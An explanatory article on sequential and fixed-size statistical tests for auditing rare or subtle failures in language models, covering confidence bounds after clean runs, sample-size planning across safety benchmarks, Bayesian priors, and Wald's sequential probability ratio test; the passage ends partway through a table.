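# Sequential statistical testing for auditing rare or subtle model behaviours

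## What an audit of a rare behaviour measures

Sequential statistical tests analyse data as they arrive, under rules that let the investigator stop once the evidence is strong enough. Auditors of language models use them alongside older tests with a fixed sample size to estimate how often a model does something harmful, such as giving working instructions for making chlorine gas, or whether bad advice has become slightly more common after an update. In both cases, the auditor checks a sample of answers to draw conclusions about the far larger number that nobody has checked.

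By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on the study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events as eventual certainties at large scale. For example, if a model fails once in a million answers, a billion answers will contain about a thousand failures, but an evaluation of 300 prompts has a 0.03% chance of showing even one.

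### Trials, failures and the failure rate

A trial consists of one prompt, one answer from the model and one label. A grader, either a person or another model, labels the answer a failure if it shows the harmful behaviour under audit and clean if it does not. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial ends in failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that p depends on how the evaluator elicits, samples and scores the answers as well as on the model, so a change in any of these can move the rate while the model stays the same. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers raises p. A change of temperature, the decoding setting that flattens or sharpens the model's next-token probabilities before sampling, can also move p, as can the phrasing of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and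 Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance of a measured score into terms for the test item, the wording of the prompt, and the way each of these interacts with temperature and with the choice of model. A usable statement of a failure rate therefore specifies the model, the prompt distribution, the decoding setting and the grader.

Of these, readers probably forget the prompt distribution most often. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a dataset of chatbot conversations. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries; a neural measure gave nearly the same gap. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble the traffic of actual attackers, as their designers intended. Either way,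 a clean run on benchmark prompts bounds the failure rate only on prompts like those. If a model fails only on requests in a language that the benchmark lacks, even a thousand clean answers will not reveal the failure. Applying the result to the prompts users will send requires a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to them.

### Which prompt, and which answer

Each trial is random in two ways. The auditor draws a prompt from the distribution, and the model then samples an answer, which may differ the next time the auditor sends the same prompt. The per-prompt rate q(x) is the probability that the model produces a failure when it answers prompt x. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability and found many queries for which it is small but not zero, including some that the model refuses on most attempts. The failure rate p is the average of q(x) over the prompt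 distribution.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of chance with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a trial that scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean answer, it reads

p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))].

Wang calls the variance of q(x) across prompts data noise and the average of q(x)(1 − q(x)) prediction noise. Running each prompt many times and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise, but only more prompts can reduce the data noise.

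Suppose Model A has a 0.1% chance of failing each time it answers, whatever the prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. Both have p = 0.1%, and an auditor who draws a fresh prompt for each trial and takes one answer cannot tell them apart. Suppose the auditor instead draws 300 prompts and asks each one ten times. Model A produces no failures in the 3,000 answers about 5% of the time. Model B produces none about 74% of the time, because it fails only if the 300 prompts include one of its bad ones. An auditor who treated the 3,000 answers as independent trials would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence about Model B.

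Data noise is sometimes irrelevant. Wang's example is a driving-knowledge test with a published list of questions, where only performance on those questions matters. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) likewise treats a single prompt, a fixed bank of 32 prompts and a whole population of prompts as different targets in its simulations. A safety audit usually concerns the population, since users will write prompts that no auditor has sampled.

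### The upper bound after a clean audit

Take the simple design: n fresh prompts, one answer to each, all trials independent. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks as p grows. At some value of p a clean run becomes so improbable that the auditor is willing to rule out that value and everything above it. With 5% as the cut-off, the upper bound solves

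(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For n = 300 the rule gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. As a check, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would produce 300 clean answers in a row with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Kaur calculates the same bound for two benchmark sizes, getting 0.57% after 520 clean prompts and 0.14% after 2,100. These bounds are weak at the scale of deployment. A failure rate just under 0.99% would mean nearly ten million failures in a billion answers, and an auditor would need about three million clean answers to lower the bound to one in a million.

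The rule comes from medicine, where a trial often ends without a single case of a feared side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned that zero observed events do not justify a conclusion of zero risk. Drug-safety practice uses 3/n under regulatory requirements, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which also notes that an event no trial participant suffered can look more common than it is if staff use the bound to assign it a frequency. This happens because the bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the rate, and a small sample makes it high.

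Published bounds for the same data can differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. The calculation above is one-sided, with all 5% of the permitted error on the side of underestimating the rate. A two-sided 95% interval allots 2.5% to each side, and *Scoring What Matters* gives its upper end after n clean draws as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. For 300 clean answers, that is 1.22% instead of 0.99%. General-purpose methods can produce a worse discrepancy. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, can only draw zeros from a clean run, so its interval shrinks to the single point zero, implying certainty even after three answers. The interval based on Student's t distribution has the same problem.

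### The exact bound when failures occur

Once the sample contains failures, the same reasoning needs one more step. With k failures in n trials, the auditor looks for the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to place i failures among n trials. The solution is the one-sided upper bound of Clopper and Pearson, who published the method in 1934. With k = 0 the sum has a single term and the formula reduces to the one for a clean run. The method is "exact" in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for rare events. Because failures come in whole numbers, its real confidence is often somewhat above the stated level.

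As an audit grows, the upper bound on the failure rate falls gradually but jumps whenever a failure appears. After 299 clean answers the bound is just below 1%, and a failure on the next answer raises it to 1.57%. With two failures in 300 answers it would be 2.08%, and with three, 2.56%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows such jumps in 99% intervals for one model at two temperatures. At one temperature, no harmful answer appeared and the lower bound stayed at zero. At the other, four appeared and the bounds changed abruptly as the samples accumulated.

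The meaning of an audit's result depends on what k and n count. In the model card for Claude 2, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes a two-sided exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this rate. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card gives only the number of flagged prompts, not the number of flagged responses. For one of the four prompts, Anthropic noted that about half of the sampled responses went wrong. The interval is valid for the rate per prompt under that procedure, but users receive individual responses, and the rate per response cannot be calculated from the card.

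### What 95% confidence means

After 300 clean answers, an auditor may write that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Most people will read this as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that reading among 25 common errors. The 95% describes the procedure. Over many audits in which every assumption holds, at least 95% of the bounds lie above the true rate, but any single bound is either above it or not.

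If a thousand auditors each test 300 answers from a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1%, about 951 of them will see at least one failure and correctly report an upper bound of 1.57% or higher. The other 49 will see no failures and report a bound of 0.99%, which is too low. About 95% of the bounds are therefore correct, as the method guarantees, even though every bound from a clean audit is wrong. How far to trust a clean audit in practice depends on how common unsafe models are among those that auditors test. Calculating a probability for the failure rate itself requires this information, in the form of a prior distribution, and the resulting interval is called a Bayesian credible interval.

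People trained in statistics also misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology. It found persistent misunderstandings in every group, and participants often mistook a confidence interval for a range of probable true values.

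Greenland and colleagues also stress that the guarantee depends on every assumption, including that nobody chose which analysis to present by looking at its result. An auditor would break that assumption by running batches of 300 until one came back clean and reporting only that batch. For a model with a 1% failure rate, this takes about twenty batches on average, and the bound from the clean batch alone is worthless. Even within one batch, the exact bound assumes that the auditor fixed n in advance. Sequential tests remove this restriction. Many of them use e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever the auditor stops.

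### Certification and discovery

An upper bound is one half of a more general tool, the hypothesis test. A test rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, when the data would be too improbable if the claim were true. Lytsy and colleagues trace the usual form of this rule to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a decision procedure with a known limit, often 5%, on how frequently it rejects a true null hypothesis in the long run. The opposite mistake is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. Power is the probability of avoiding that mistake, and it depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis.

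In a certification audit, the null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above some threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set up the problem this way for dangerous capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, with a one-sided test of whether the true rate is below a threshold p₀. Rejecting the null certifies the model, so the 5% significance level limits the probability of certifying a model whose rate is at or above p₀. The test rejects exactly when the upper confidence bound on the rate falls below p₀. A failed certification is poor evidence that a model is bad, because models with rates below the threshold can often fail too. With 300 trials, a threshold of 1% and no failures allowed, a model that fails once in a thousand answers passes with probability 74%, and a model with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time.

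An audit that aims to discover behaviours starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model lacks the behaviour. In one example from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), the null hypothesis is that the model exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. If 28 of 100 summaries ran over, a test at the 5% level would reject this hypothesis, because a model with a true rate of 20% produces 28 or more only about 3% of the time. The test limits the chance of a false alarm, a report of a behaviour that the model lacks.

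Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something, but rarely show rigorously that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. This is partly because one correctly graded failure proves that the failure is possible, while no finite number of clean answers proves that it is impossible. Madras and colleagues caution that a single failure case is an anecdote, and that more evidence is needed to establish a failure mode, meaning a pattern that predicts how the model will respond to a kind of prompt. Suppose an auditor finds one failure in 300 answers. The auditor can reject the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, since only 3% of audits this size would find a failure at that rate. The auditor cannot reject a rate of one in 1,000, at which 26% of audits would find at least one failure, or certify that the rate is below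 1%, because the upper bound is 1.57%. For thresholds between one in 1,000 and 1.57%, the audit supports neither conclusion, and the auditor should report that the sample was too small to decide.

### Rare and subtle behaviours

A rare behaviour has a failure rate near zero, whereas a subtle one happens at an ordinary rate in any version of the model, and the auditor looks for a small shift in that rate. Suppose a model gives poor medical advice in 20% of its answers to a set of hard questions before an update and in 22% after it. No single answer reveals the change, because poor answers were already common before the update. With 300 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is 3.3 percentage points, which is larger than the shift itself.

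*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the resolution of a realistic comparison. It tested whether a training method had changed which queries small models could solve. With about 500 to 700 queries per comparison, the confidence intervals ruled out a net change of more than roughly 2 to 3 percentage points in the share of queries labelled solvable. The paper also compared individual queries, using 32 attempts before training and 32 after, and only 32 of 4,848 comparisons counted as changes after correction for the number of tests. It warns against reading the other 4,816 as proof of no change. Even if a behaviour is absent from all 32 answers to a prompt, the upper bound on its rate for that prompt is 8.9%.

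## How large a fixed-size audit must be: eight safety benchmarks checked

An auditor who has chosen a failure rate to rule out can work out the size of the audit before collecting a single answer. The calculation runs the exact upper bound in reverse, to find the smallest number of trials that would bring the bound down to the chosen rate. It also depends on how many failures the plan allows. Ruling out a rate p at 95% confidence takes about 3.0/p trials with no failures allowed, 4.7/p with one and 6.3/p with two. The exact numbers of independent trials are:

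| Failure rate to rule out | No failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 | 6,295,792 |

Zero-failure plans need the fewest trials, but they reject many good models. A model ten times safer than the threshold fails the audit about 26% of the time, whether the audit uses 299 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 2,995 to rule out 1 in 1,000. For the 1 in 1,000 threshold, allowing one failure in 4,742 trials cuts this rejection rate to 8%, and allowing two in 6,294 cuts it to under 3%. A model only twice as safe as that threshold passes 22%, 31% and 39% of the time when the plan allows zero, one and two failures, respectively. To give such a model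 an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 19,400 trials and has to allow up to 12 failures.

The auditor must decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose an auditor plans to pass a model after 2,995 clean answers, but sees one failure and extends the test to 4,742 answers, passing the model if there are no more failures. Under either plan alone, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 5% of the time. Switching plans after the failure raises that chance to 7.6%.

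### The weight of a clean run

The planning table limits the risk of false reassurance. Kaur takes up a related question: how far should a clean run change an auditor's belief that a model is safe? The calculation compares an unacceptable failure rate, p_u, with an acceptable one, p_s. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean run of n independent trials has probability (1 − p_u)^n at the higher rate and (1 − p_s)^n at the lower one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio,

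Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Before the audit, the auditor has some odds that the model has the higher rate rather than the lower one. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by Λ₀.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If all 520 answers are clean, Λ₀ is 0.073 for rates of 1% and 0.5%, so an auditor who began with even odds would assign 93% probability to the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same auditor would move only from 50% to 56%. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, Λ₀ is 0.97, and the clean run gives almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

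The required sample size follows from choosing τ, the largest likelihood ratio that the auditor will accept as sufficient evidence:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s).

Cutting the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) takes 458 clean answers when p_u is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. This standard is stricter than the one used for the planning table. After 299 clean answers, an auditor can rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence, but the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of only 4.5, because a clean run is also unlikely at 0.5%.

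Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, release makes sense only once the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1:100. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 clean answers when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

### One failure against a clean run

The same pair of rates can be used to weigh an audit with exactly one failure. Its likelihood ratio is

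Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

Kaur reports the strength of each result in bits, which are base-2 logarithms of the likelihood ratio. As plain factors, the figures for 520 prompts are:

| Rates compared | Clean run shifts the odds by | One failure shifts the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7, towards the lower rate | 6.8, towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7, towards the lower rate | 1.8, towards the lower rate |
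| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3, towards the lower rate | 1.5, towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03, towards the lower rate | 1.95, towards the higher rate |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003, towards the lower rate | 1.99, towards the higher rate |

When p_s is half of p_u, one failure and a clean run are equally strong evidence at p_u ≈ ln 2/n, or 0.133% for 520 prompts. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean run when p_u is below this rate, and weaker when p_u is above it. Kaur uses this finding to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless.

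That defence is weaker than it looks. For rates above 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure in 520 answers is also evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate, for example, would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur notes this change of direction, but it means that the results in the top two rows of the table do not conflict. Both support the lower rate, and zero failures support it more strongly than one. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean run the stronger evidence, only for rates between 0.13% and 0.27%.

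### The lowest rate a benchmark can certify

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a testing method as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. A benchmark provides its strongest evidence of safety when every answer is clean, and no later rescoring or aggregation of those answers can add to it. For a budget of N trials, with r = p_s/p_u, the sample-size formula then gives the lowest rate at which a clean run can still shift the odds enough:

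p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the floor is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that no feasible benchmark, however varied its prompts, can certify a model against any harm rarer than this, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

Feasibility here depends on Kaur's assumed budget of 100,000 trials. A developer that could generate and grade ten million answers would lower the floor a hundredfold. The floor is low partly because τ = 0.5 only halves the odds. If the auditor wants a tenfold shift from the same 100,000 trials, the floor rises to about 1 in 22,000.

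An auditor can also get below it by using a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, instead of more prompts. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that a testing procedure draws out a harmful answer from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If a skilled team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. That is the same shift as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would give if the failure rates were 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An auditor therefore needs the success rate against acceptable models as well as the rate against unsafe ones, which is what attack studies usually report.

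These percentages are illustrative, and measuring real ones requires reference models known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur also warns that a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial if each prompt is chosen based on the previous answer.

### The eight suites

Kaur compares these requirements with the sizes of eight published test suites, which range from 250 prompts in XSTest to 2,100 in a Chinese subset of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false reassurance below 5% when the failure rate is 1%. None is large enough when the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a model would show no failures 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the SafetyBench subset.

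Telling two models apart is harder still. In simulations with 8,000 repetitions per setting, the power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% for the smallest suite to 59% for the largest. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

Kaur audited the suites' sample sizes without running any model on them, and the calculations distinguished the suites only by their number of prompts. The harm rates were assumptions based on published estimates. Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges all of this and does not rank the suites by quality. The findings apply equally to any test with the same number of independent trials.

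Kaur also sets out which claims an evaluation supports at each harm rate. A developer running AdvBench may claim a tenfold shift towards safety for a category of harm with a 1% base rate, but only an upper bound of 1 in 174 (0.57%) for a category with a 0.01% base rate. In practice, the developer runs the test because it doesn't know the base rate. Whatever the category, 520 clean answers are strong evidence against a rate of 1% and weak evidence against 0.1%. Reporting the upper bound conveys both facts without assuming a base rate.

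Even the raw counts needed for such a bound are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact counts of both failures and trials.

### The choice of rates and the count of trials

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on which two rates are compared. For 520 clean answers and an unacceptable rate of 1%, the ratio is 13.7 if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 111 if it is 0.1%, and 1.7 if it is 0.9%. An auditor who chose the rates after seeing the data could make the same clean run look decisive or nearly useless. The upper bound avoids this problem because it involves no second rate.

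The assumption of independence is the other weak point. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that answers one of them cleanly will probably answer the others cleanly too. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a family. Under the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such data, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 2.6% chance of a clean run, compared with 0.5% if the trials were independent. A clean run then shifts the odds towards a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate by a factor of 6.2, down from 13.7.

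### Bayesian bounds

Kaur's calculation is Bayesian, but it considers only two possible failure rates for the model. A fuller analysis spreads the auditor's prior belief over every rate from 0 to 1. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because it is simple to update. After k failures in n trials, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b are roughly equivalent to the numbers of failures and clean answers the auditor has already counted.

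The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally likely. After 300 clean answers it becomes Beta(1, 301), which has a 95% upper bound of 0.99%. This nearly equals the classical upper bound, but it lets the auditor say that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%. Another standard choice for an auditor without strong opinions is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It corresponds to the smoothed estimate (k + ½)/(n + 1) in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). With this prior, the same 300 answers give a bound of 0.64%, about a third lower than with the uniform prior, although both priors are meant to express ignorance.

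Suppose earlier audits of similar models lead the auditor to expect about one failure in a thousand answers, expressed as a Beta(1, 999) prior. This prior gives a 95% bound of 0.30% before any testing, and 300 clean answers lower it to 0.23%. That is much lower than the classical bound, but most of the difference comes from the prior. NIST's *How can Bayesian methodology be used for reliability evaluation?* lists shorter test time among the advantages of the Bayesian approach and the danger of inaccurate prior information among its disadvantages.

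For very rare failures, the bound depends almost entirely on the prior. To reach a 95% bound of one in a million with a Beta(1, b) prior, b plus the number of clean answers must be about 2,995,731. An auditor who can run only 10,000 trials therefore needs a b of about 2,985,731, which means being 95% sure before testing that the rate is below 1.0034 in a million.

When an audit finds no failures, even a weak prior can strongly affect the estimated failure rate. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a prior worth two observations, which after 31 labels carries only 6% of the weight in the estimated rate. That influence is small enough for ordinary success rates. But if the prior has mean m, the estimated failure rate after n answers without a failure is 2m/(n + 2), which is proportional to m however long the audit runs. After 300 such answers,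 a prior mean of 50% gives an estimate of 0.33%, and a prior mean of 0.1% gives 0.0007%. The absolute difference is small, but over a billion answers the first estimate implies about 3.3 million failures and the second about 6,600.

### The precedent of ultra-reliable software

Software engineers had this argument in 1993 about aircraft controls and other systems whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs during testing did not make the approach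 practical. Extrapolating from the record of one experimental program, Butler and Finelli found that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Auditors of language models are in a better position because they can run thousands of copies at once instead of waiting for flights to finish. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing much faster than real time could make very low rates measurable for some slow systems. They added that testers must also determine whether each output is correct (grading, in a language model audit), which often takes longer than producing it.

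Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the Bayesian version of this argument. If an observer starts from a form of complete ignorance and a program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%. Similarly, under a uniform prior, 300 clean answers from a model leave a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 300. Littlewood and Strigini also asked how strongly an observer must already believe that a program will survive a million hours for 1,000 hours of clean testing to raise that belief to 50%. In one of their examples, the observer had to start at 46%, so the testing added only four percentage points.

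Later work tries to limit the prior's influence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the assessor only how much probability to place in a few broad ranges of failure rate, then use the least favourable prior that fits those answers. In their example, the goal is a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. A uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free tasks. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The uniform prior's exact shape within those ranges had therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the testing that the cautious calculation requires.

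For harms below the floor, Kaur advises relying on evidence other than benchmarks. Littlewood and Strigini had examined the equivalents for software, including the developer's record with similar products, formal proofs and redundant designs. They concluded that combining such evidence would only slightly raise the reliability that anyone could demonstrate. They also described an alternative, which was to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took this approach. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

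## Stopping when the evidence is enough: testing that a capability is absent

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot do anything dangerous enough to matter. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers this a good argument for systems with low capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as evaluation results approach the threshold above which a system would need stronger safeguards.

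The exact test of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi supports a claim that a capability is absent when the exact upper bound on the failure rate falls below a threshold, p₀. A failure here is an answer in which the model manages the dangerous task. Applying their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, an evaluation of 50 attempts has no power against a threshold of 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would produce no failures in 50 attempts about 60% of the time. The lowest failure rate that 50 attempts without a failure can rule out is 5.8%.

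Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that random sampling can certify a model's average performance on a stated distribution, whatever the model's internal structure. If the claim must hold separately in m unrelated settings, the number of samples needed can grow in proportion to m. They also prove that black-box tests cannot, in general, certify that a model never fails, because its errors may fall on a few inputs that nobody tries. For the tasks and model classes they study, distinguishing a perfect model from one that fails on M of N possible inputs takes at least on the order of N/M queries. With a trillion inputs and a thousand failures, that is about a billion queries.

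### Extending an audit after a failure

If an auditor plans to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 2,995 clean answers but extends the audit to 4,742 after one failure, the risk of false reassurance rises from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension to 6,294 answers, where the ordinary 95% bound would allow two failures, raises the risk to 9.4%, and a third raises it to nearly 11%. With no limit on extensions, the model would be certain to pass eventually, because random variation would at some point push the observed failure rate far enough below the true one.

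Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice to the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. In 1954 Francis Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers still continued to do it. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking their results for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A researcher who led a well-known study on "power posing" later recalled adding participants in small batches and checking the effect along the way, which at the time "seemed like saving money".

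An auditor may also reasonably want to save money by stopping early. If the first 500 answers contain twenty failures, there is little point in collecting the other 2,495. To stop early, the auditor needs a test whose error guarantee accounts for decisions made during data collection.

### Wald's two boundaries

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two failure rates, an unacceptable rate p₀ and a lower, acceptable rate p₁. After each answer, the auditor updates the likelihood ratio

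Lₙ = (p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − k),

where k is the number of failures so far. This is the inverse of the ratio Kaur uses to weigh benchmark results, so here large values favour safety. The auditor certifies the model when Lₙ reaches an upper boundary A, gives up when it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise collects another answer.

Let α be the permitted risk of false reassurance and β the permitted risk of refusing a model whose rate is p₁. Wald's approximate boundaries are A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). For α = 5% and β = 20%, A is 16 and B is about 0.21.

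If p₀ is 1 in 1,000 and p₁ is 1 in 10,000, each clean answer multiplies the ratio by about 1.0009 and each failure divides it by ten. The ratio reaches the upper boundary if the first 3,079 answers are all clean. A failure among the first 827 answers ends the audit. A first failure after that lowers the ratio, but the audit continues.

Wald's formulas treat the ratio as landing exactly on a boundary. This is nearly true at the upper boundary, which the ratio approaches in tiny steps, but a failure can take the ratio far below the lower one. In this example, the boundaries from these formulas give a false-reassurance risk of 5.6%, slightly above the 5% limit, and a power of 89%. Boundaries of 1/α = 20 and β = 0.2 reduce the risk to 4.5% with the same power.

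With these safer boundaries, the audit takes 3,665 answers on average if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and 1,488 if it is 1 in 1,000. The nearest fixed-size plan uses 4,742 answers, allows one failure and has 92% power. An auditor following that plan can also stop at the second failure, which lowers the averages to about 4,600 and 1,940. The sequential test needs 20% to 23% fewer answers on average than the fixed plan with this early stop, but has slightly less power.

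Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, at either of the two rates, Wald's test needs no more trials on average than any other test with error probabilities as low. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than the exact test when the capability is absent. The reduction depends on how far apart the two rates are. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a fixed-size test with 80% power needs about 19,400 trials. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 12,400 on average, or 36% fewer.

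When every answer is clean, a zero-failure plan needs 2,995 answers, fewer than the sequential test with either upper boundary. The sequential test needs more because it can continue after a failure.

### Testing as betting

The likelihood ratio also has a reading as a gambler's wealth, which explains why the auditor can stop at any time. Suppose the auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets, before each answer, that it will be clean. In the example above, a clean answer multiplies the wealth by 0.9999/0.999 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the expected multiplier is

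0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1.

The bet is fair at that rate and loses money on average at any higher rate. So if the null hypothesis is true, the auditor's expected wealth cannot exceed 1, whatever stopping rule the auditor uses. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process.

Ville's inequality uses this property to limit the risk of error. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the auditor stops when the wealth reaches 20 or the budget runs out. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, the expected wealth at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The same argument works for any budget, and in general the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who certifies at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of wrongly certifying that the capability is absent.

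The table compares this rule with repeated use of the ordinary bound. Each percentage is the chance that a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes with that number of failures.

| Failures so far | Clean answers needed to reach a wealth of 20 | Chance of passing here | Total answers needed for the ordinary bound | Chance of passing here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 3.6% | 2,995 | 5.0% |
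| 1 | 5,884 | 0.9% | 4,742 | 2.6% |
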